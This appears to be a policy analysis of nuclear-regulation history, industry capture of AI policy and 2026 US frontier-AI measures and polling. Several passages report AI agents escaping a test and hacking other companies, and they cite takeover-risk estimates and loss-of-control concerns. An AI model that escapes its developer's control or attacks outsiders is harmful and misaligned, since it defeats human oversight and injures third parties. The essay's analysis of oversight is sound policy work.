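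The AEC began to reform itself under this pressure. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in 1971 to fight its own political battles. In 1973 his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division and into a new one of its own. Shaw then left. Both changes came before Congress acted.

On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. Its two successors started work on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons and breeder reactor programs. The second agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, the same year Congress abolished the Joint Committee.

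Rofer calls the cut in safety research the "final straw" that led to the split. The cut certainly contributed, but Congress had another motive. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and both President Richard Nixon and Congress wanted one agency to run research on every kind of energy. The AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start, and an agency in charge of coal and solar research could not reasonably keep licensing nuclear plants. Public concern explains why the regulators got their own agency better than it explains why the reorganization happened in 1974.

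It still matters that concern about reactors had grown for a decade before Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The shorter alarm over recombinant DNA produced no federal law, a difference one would expect from Lavertu's findings.

### Whether the separate regulator escaped the problem

The NRC's historian wrote that by separating the regulator from the promoter, the country had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" (NRC 2014), though the agency was describing itself. The split did fix the most specific fault, because Congress gave the NRC its own research office and its staff no longer had to ask the promoters for safety data. Rofer is wrong that the NRC has no money for safety research.

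Attitudes were slower to change, since most of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The accident began with a stuck valve and a slow leak, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water. LOFT's designers had been concerned with big pipe breaks, which were a different problem, so Rofer goes too far in suggesting that the canceled research might have prevented the accident.

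The political pressure then changed direction. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues from the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP), describes a "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when critics in Congress thought the NRC was too strict and threatened its budget. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new inspection system that concentrates on the most serious risks. Later that decade, Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of new plants (EIRP, 2026). The wave didn't arrive, and the agency shrank again. The companies it regulates pay most of its budget through fees, so it also has to listen to their complaints about cost.

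A separate regulator is better than one that also promotes nuclear power, as the AEC did, but politicians can still push it toward promotion. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, which is close to what Libby had wanted in 1955. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he fired one of its commissioners. Longstreth and colleagues think the recent reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warn that careless changes could make the public lose confidence in it.

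### What the comparison can't tell us about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They range from proposals for an international inspection agency to borrowed rules on accident reporting. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a policy that worked for reactors wouldn't work for AI.

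The biggest difference between the AEC and governments that test AI models today is ownership. In 1946 the American government owned all the bomb material and employed, through contractors, nearly everyone who understood it. Even in 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 staff and 125,000 contract workers. It could have learned almost anything it wanted to know about reactor safety, but it chose not to hurry. Today private companies hold the AI models and the expertise. The AEC's history is a good warning about putting promotion and safety in one office, as the EU has partly done with its AI Office, but it is much less useful for working out how to get information from a company that would rather not share it.

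Reactors are also easy to find. A license covers one machine at one site, where an inspector can return a year later. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to rely on controlling physical things such as uranium, because a leaked secret can't be taken back. An AI model is a file, but some of the scholars Hatz reviews would control the advanced chips that developers need for training, which are the closest equivalent to uranium. However, chips emit no radiation to detect, and controlling them does much less good once somebody has released a trained model for anyone to copy.

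People also agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because they had seen Hiroshima. Vermeer points out that descriptions of an AI catastrophe still lack the detail that planners had for nuclear war. The difference is smaller for power reactors, since experts argued about reactor accidents for decades and the government licensed plants anyway. But the engineers agreed on what to measure. They could calculate how hot a core would get without water, and an experiment in Idaho could prove the calculation wrong. AI researchers haven't agreed on what to measure for loss of control, so even a government that funded the research generously and kept it away from the people promoting AI would still have to pay someone to work out what to test.

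## Industry insiders in AI policy

The Atomic Energy Commission employed the people who understood reactors, but most people who have built a frontier model work for one of a few companies or have recently left one. Governments therefore hire them, ask for their advice and sometimes read bills they have drafted. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology law, describes how lawmakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the companies that have the expertise, and those companies "are not disinterested".

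For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence on policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the industry's influence over academics, and nine named its control of information. Seven mentioned the status AI companies enjoy among officials, and seven mentioned the companies' influence on the media. These counts don't measure how often each channel changed a policy.

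The experts mostly feared that capture would leave the United States with weak AI rules or none. Stigler worried instead that an industry would get rules that kept out its competitors. Critics accused Anthropic of both kinds of capture within six weeks in 2026.

### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 until March 2026. He kept his job at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive the rule if it finds an official's stake too small to affect the work.

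Sacks's first waiver, in March 2025, covered the whole digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR story from December 2025 on The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the paperwork "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the ethics office had found no conflicts.

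Sacks could keep working for Craft because he was a "special government employee", a temporary post limited to 130 days in any 365. In a September 2025 letter, eight members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day, he would have reached the limit on July 25. The White House said it counted only the days he spent on the job, but it didn't publish the count, so outsiders couldn't check it.

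Sacks was the main author of Trump's order against state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. The case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most do, because the industry asked for the policy and an official with industry investments helped deliver it. A critic would still have to show that the public is worse off. Showing that his investments mattered is also hard, since Sacks believes in fast AI development and might have written the same order without them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of the order, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment".

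### Advisory posts, borrowed staff and jobs after government

After leaving the White House post, Sacks became co-chair of the president's science advisory council. The Daily Signal lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen among the council's members. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, 12 of the 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with large AI investments. The council only gives advice and can't block a rule, but it can set an agenda. With one outsider, it is unlikely to spend much time on problems that its other members would rather avoid.

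In September 2023, Mistral's Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, joined a similar committee advising the French government on generative AI. Two months later, France publicly opposed the EU's rules on general-purpose models. His advice may have mattered, but the government wanted a French rival to OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to change its mind.

Companies can also help pay for a legislature's staff. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The association chose the fellows, who didn't work for the companies. The Senate badly needed the expertise, but its members could have funded it themselves for very little money.

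People move from government to industry too. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give the money to charity. Britain's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for the companies until two years after he left office, but it had no power to punish him if he did. The government abolished the watchdog that month and gave its work to other bodies.

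### Lobbying on the EU code and campaign money in America

The EU asked independent experts to write its code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that the companies building the models got their own workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups had far less chance to speak. Developers had to be consulted because they would have to follow the code, but consulting them didn't require giving other participants less time.

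The results were mixed. Between drafts, large-scale discrimination went from a risk that every signatory had to assess to an optional one. The final code, published in July 2025, still covers loss of control and weapons, and still expects developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators in most cases. Meta lobbied against the code and then refused to sign it, which suggests that the industry didn't get everything it wanted. The technology industry's spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

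In the United States, companies and their investors can also pay to influence elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms, more than 12 times the US center's annual budget. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI rules.

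Safety advocates may welcome the second donation, but AI industry money now funds both sides of the argument. A legislator who wins with Anthropic's help will find it awkward to vote for a rule that Anthropic opposes, even if the rule would make people safer.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal and found that the company had worked out preemption (overriding state laws) far more fully than how to measure risks or who would assess them. If Congress passed such a plan as written, companies would get relief from state laws before the public got protection.

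Anthropic's plan looked stronger. According to The Decoder, it would require independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and use a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

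*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to it or the evaluators. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would be required to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone.

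Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft bill turned the June ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about passing a bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He also said that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model because that power was substantial, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws.

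Some of this is persuasive, because any company with Anthropic's history with the government would want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government had also tried to cut the company off from military contractors.

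The defense of the thresholds is weaker. California uses them to define the disasters that developers must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would make the government prove such a disaster was imminent before it could act, which is much harder. The hack of Hugging Face in July probably wouldn't have qualified. Cimino also compared the court process to workplace safety law, but Mowshowitz notes that in a workplace emergency a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

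Critics who call the draft weak need to show that it would protect people less than the law they would otherwise have. They can show this at the state level, because a state that can now suspend a dangerous model would lose that power. It is less certain that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop overall, because Cimino says the government would keep its export controls and national security powers, and it had just used one of them against Anthropic.

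Some critics go further and say Anthropic put its business first. The best evidence is the loss of the June plan's system for assigning evaluators. Fear of an unpredictable government gives a company good reason to ask for a judge, but it doesn't explain why the company should get to pick its own evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that payment couldn't depend on the results, and under the June plan companies would have hired evaluators too. But a company that picks its own evaluator can still decline to rehire one who finds too many problems.

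The draft never became law, so it was at most an attempt at capture. The leak helped stop it, since Anthropic promised changes within days of the text becoming public.

### Amodei's November plan and the reply from Sacks

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay that mentioned earlier accusations of "regulatory capture" against the company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for a law that he published on November 30. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or evaluators licensed by them, would test the model. Other evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would stop a much stronger model from immediately helping to build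 the next one, and the law would limit how fast capabilities could grow across the industry.

| Anthropic's 2026 proposals | Who tests models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| June framework | Independent evaluators, with a system for assigning them | A general power to block risky models |
| October draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order, after proof of an imminent disaster |
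| November principles | Government agencies or evaluators they license | An administrative decision that follows a set process |

The November plan addresses most of the complaints about the October draft, but it is an essay, and writing an essay costs a company much less than lobbying for a bill. If Anthropic is serious about the plan, the next draft it gives Congress should include licensed evaluators and a blocking power that can be used without going to court first.

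Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed rules would cover models trained with more than a set number of calculations, and Sacks said this cutoff was about 100 times below the level of leading models. He argued that smaller developers would therefore have to pay for safeguards meant for the largest ones.

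The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs $5 million a year. That is a third of the training cost for a company that spends $15 million on its model, but about 0.3% for one that spends $1.5 billion. Congress could fix this by raising the cutoff or by keeping the expensive duties for the largest developers. The EU already uses the same cutoff for its strictest rules on models, and small European firms can still build models below it.

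The charge of capture is true only if the plan would help Anthropic at the public's expense and Anthropic intends that. The limit on the industry's speed could more plausibly have that effect than the cutoff could. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead and spends less to do it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the September proposal, and an agreement among competitors to move more slowly would normally raise antitrust concerns.

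Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading company most. The company with the strongest model gains the most from using it to build the next one, so a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, and says it has delayed training its next model from November to January. These are real sacrifices if the company is telling the truth about why it made them, which outsiders can't fully check. They are smaller than those it proposes for every company, but a company that waited three months alone might fall behind.

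Sacks has his own interests, since Craft invests in smaller AI companies, but that doesn't make him wrong about compliance costs. In September he argued that developers should be responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This alternative is harder to defend against his own charge, because if developers decide for themselves what counts as safe, the industry has more control over policy than it would under any of Amodei's proposals. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company could put the public at risk.

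On this evidence, "regulatory capture" is a reasonable concern about who should choose the cutoff and the speed limit, but it does not describe the whole plan well. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Few people outside Anthropic have embraced Amodei's version, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception as "chilly".

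### The case for insiders

To test a frontier model well, a government needs people who know how developers train one, where they hide its weaknesses and which results look too good. Very few people have learned this outside an AI company. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had also worked at OpenAI. Former employees aren't always lenient with their old employers, and the institute went on to report ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

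Shutting out AI companies wouldn't produce a neutral regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, argues that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies would also try to influence the rules to protect their own work from automation. It adds that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

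This case is much stronger for testers than for people like Sacks. An engineer who has trained large models knows things that a civil servant can't easily learn. An investor's knowledge of the industry is useful too, but a president can ask for it without giving the investor control of policy.

### Which safeguards work

Recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests, works best for someone with a narrow job and few investments. A tester who used to work at Anthropic can leave Anthropic's models to a colleague. An adviser who covers all of AI policy and holds hundreds of AI investments would have to recuse himself from almost everything, which is why the White House gave Sacks waivers. For a post like his, selling the investments is the only serious option.

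Restrictions on later jobs need more care because the evidence is mixed. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for access as well as expertise, which is a good argument for banning former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, except in the agency's Washington office, perhaps because toughness showed off their skills. A ban on contact with former colleagues therefore seems wiser than a ban on working in the industry, which would also deter engineers who don't want to spend two years away from a field that changes every few months.

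Better pay helps governments hire and keep staff. The UK institute attracted at least two of the EU AI Office's staff with higher salaries. But governments can't match what AI companies pay, so raising salaries does little to reduce the temptation of a future job in industry. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Universities could supply some of it if their researchers had enough computing power and access to models.

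The best evidence is about who picks the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The new auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than whether a model might escape its developer's control, but auditors hired by the factories had the same incentives as an AI evaluator who wants to be hired again.

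Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more than any outside tester does now. But if Anthropic can choose them, end their contracts and redact what they publish, as it redacted an earlier evaluator's evidence, the public will learn from them only what the company allows. A government could solve much of this problem by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

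## Public alarm about AI and the US response in 2026

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could assign evaluators to AI companies and bill the companies for them. By the fall of 2026, most Americans wanted checks of roughly this kind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The year is therefore a good test of whether public attention brings oversight. By early December, officials had gained earlier access to some new models and restricted a few releases, but Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models.

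### Concern before and after the summer's incidents

Quinnipiac published its poll on September 30, about two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. It found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That question is easy to say yes to, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. The question about safety standards is better evidence because it mentioned a tradeoff, slower AI development, although most respondents would lose very little from that.

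AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too quick. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, President Trump's main reason for resisting a slowdown.

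Most of this concern predated the summer's incidents. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 59% of voters already thought AI was moving too quickly. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The question also offered "too much" and "about the right amount", so it doesn't seem to have pushed people toward that answer. The incidents gave people a vivid example of the danger but didn't change their general view much. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

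Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A government that focuses on hackers is therefore addressing the more common fear, even if it does too little about loss of control.

### How much AI mattered to voters

AI was a much lower political priority for the public than these numbers suggest. In mid-2026, it barely appeared in most polls that asked people to rank issues and was far behind prices, jobs and health care, though it was climbing quickly.

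Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked registered voters which party would do better on seven "top issues", including AI. The pollsters chose the list, so it doesn't show where voters would have ranked AI. However, 16% had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% for each other issue, which may be a sign that AI mattered less to voters. They may just not have known the parties' positions on AI yet, but voters tend to know the parties' positions on issues that decide their votes.

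In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but that doesn't show how many would change their votes over it.

Neither party had a secure advantage on AI. Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, but AP-NORC found them ahead by only 23% to 21%, with 39% saying they trusted neither party. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording, because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it. AP-NORC also polled all adults, while Quinnipiac's figure covers registered voters.

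Some of the attention AI did get had little to do with dangerous models. Data centers were an issue in several major races, and RealClearPolling describes a poll in which 29% of respondents were most worried about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about losing jobs to AI. Legislators who hear mostly about electric bills have little reason to fund model testing.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well. Politicians may conclude that supporting AI rules is politically safe, which could matter even if few people voted on the issue.

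### Whom the public trusted

Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and another 21% had some. Trust in the government was also low. In the January Fox News poll, 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39% in 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts in every age group, though Republicans were divided. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

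So most Americans wanted the government to impose rules on AI and doubted that it would do it well. These views are compatible, because people who trust neither the companies nor the politicians have a good reason to want independent inspectors who publish their results. But opponents of regulation can use the same distrust to argue that a federal regulator would make things worse.

### The June order and its secret framework

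Trump signed the government's main measure on frontier models on June 2, after Anthropic had held back Mythos and before the July escapes.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House invited AI executives to the ceremony, then canceled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

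The May draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gave officials a way to get information but no new power to demand it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorizes compulsory licensing. The order also told budget officials to "identify funding opportunities" for AI cybersecurity, but that instruction does not itself provide money. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried instead that such an open-ended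 order could give officials more ways to control AI.

Events within weeks gave Thierer's worry some support. The government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export rules. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't want this process to become "the long-term default". By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

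The legal basis was doubtful. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and the order didn't rely on one. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export rules probably didn't cover the Anthropic models. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. OpenAI complied anyway. After the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year, a company could reasonably expect trouble if it refused an officially voluntary request.

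In early August the White House said it had finished the testing framework that the June order called for. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that this came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. But the deadline was August 1, 60 days after Trump signed the order, so the framework would have been due even if the agents had never escaped.

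The White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could hurt the UK institute.

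### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By then, several AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were asking for slower development.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump hosted AI companies at the White House for a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. According to ABC News, the administration hadn't said by early November how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Without monitoring, the accord has little force, though a company that publicly breaks a promise to the president might still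 suffer for it.

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies, consumer groups and religious organizations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Open Magazine lists its four leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, who had led the Defense Department's negotiations with Anthropic. The commerce secretary, whose department contains the US center, isn't among them. The center's budget remained at $10 million. The task force could stop agencies from giving companies conflicting instructions, but Trump didn't announce any new powers or money for it.

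Trump also commissioned a report on AI risks from his industry-dominated science advisory council. It could add information if he publishes it.

Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone had changed since September, but he hadn't committed to any particular rule.

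| 2026 measure | Money | Legal power | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier order, June | Only a search for funding | None | Early access for officials if developers agree |
| Limits on Anthropic and OpenAI models, June | None known | Disputed export powers and informal pressure | Little for the public |
| Testing framework, August | None known | None in the order behind it | Classified test results for officials |
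| Company accord, September | None known | None | No announced way to check compliance |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | None known | None | No new reporting duty |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | None until Congress appropriates it | A power to block dangerous models | Evaluations by or for a new regulator |

### The three proposals in Congress

In early December, Transformer compared three major proposals from members of Congress for regulating frontier AI. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The industry's earlier attempt failed in the Senate because it would have done so.

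Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could stop a model but would have no fixed list of safety requirements to judge it against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It comes closest to the "FDA for AI" that some administration officials floated in the spring, before the White House ruled out compulsory approval in its own order.

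The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by doing something the developers didn't intend, as in the July hack.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, so they can schedule hearings and votes if these proposals have to start again. According to Transformer, the election made strong legislation much more likely. That seems right, although Trump opposes "robust regulation" and may veto what Congress passes.

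### Pressure from security officials, companies and China

The interests of security agencies explain the June measures better than public alarm does, since the NSA decides which models qualify and the tests focus on hacking. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described instructions that same month to use AI faster and protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. These agencies had reasons to want early access to a model like Mythos whether or not voters had heard of it.

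Pressure from companies explains much of what the order left out, and the canceled ceremony is unusually direct evidence of it. But the companies didn't control the outcome, since the government later restricted the newest products of two leading developers.

Competition with China gave officials reasons both to oppose rules that slowed American developers and to keep the best models away from foreigners. RANE, which analyzes political risk for businesses, warns that limits on foreign access could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. The race is central to how the administration presents its policy. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website features three executive orders, on science, data centers and exports, but not the June security order.

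Public alarm more plausibly explains the accord and the task force, which came shortly before the election and cost the government almost nothing. Politicians have an incentive to make such gestures when many people are worried but few will change their votes over it. Appeals from AI executives probably also contributed, so the timing alone isn't enough to show that voters were responsible.

### Whether political will is now the bottleneck

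Some AI safety advocates argue that the main obstacle is now getting companies to adopt the many useful precautions researchers already know. In their view, companies skip some of these because they are racing each other, so governments have to enforce them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has described a list of about 40 measures, none of them apparently very hard, that would deal with much of the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He now expects companies to adopt far fewer of them than he once expected.

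His colleague Ryan Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort, and about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. He has since lowered his estimate of how much such an agreement would help. These are informed guesses, but they show why advocates think that persuading officials could matter as much as another research result.

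They also doubt that a disaster would be enough to persuade officials, because those who don't already understand how people could lose control of AI may treat an escaped agent as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. The emphasis on hacking in 2026 fits this fear. In the middle of the year, one advocate counted only 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, up from a handful in early 2023.

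A lack of political will can't be the only obstacle. The UK institute's directors said that proof of safety was missing, and a law can't provide that proof, though it could give researchers more time and money to work on it.

The main counterargument is that frightened politicians write bad rules and then keep them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a supposedly voluntary order had turned into compulsory approval within a month. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework voluntary "in name only", although the two think tanks usually disagree about regulation. When the criteria for approval are secret, officials can easily favor or punish a company, and outsiders have difficulty checking whether the system makes models safer.

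Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June restrictions an overreaction to predictable problems. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". The result, he said, was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. PYMNTS reprinted his remarks.

Khan's explanation suggests that the problems blamed on haste came partly from earlier neglect. Officials could have hired testers and published criteria in 2025, when they had more time. They will have the same problem with any new law if Congress grants the power to block models before it funds staff who can evaluate them. The SAFE AI draft allows some time for hiring, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers would probably release several new models before then, so the voluntary system would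 still need published criteria and more staff.
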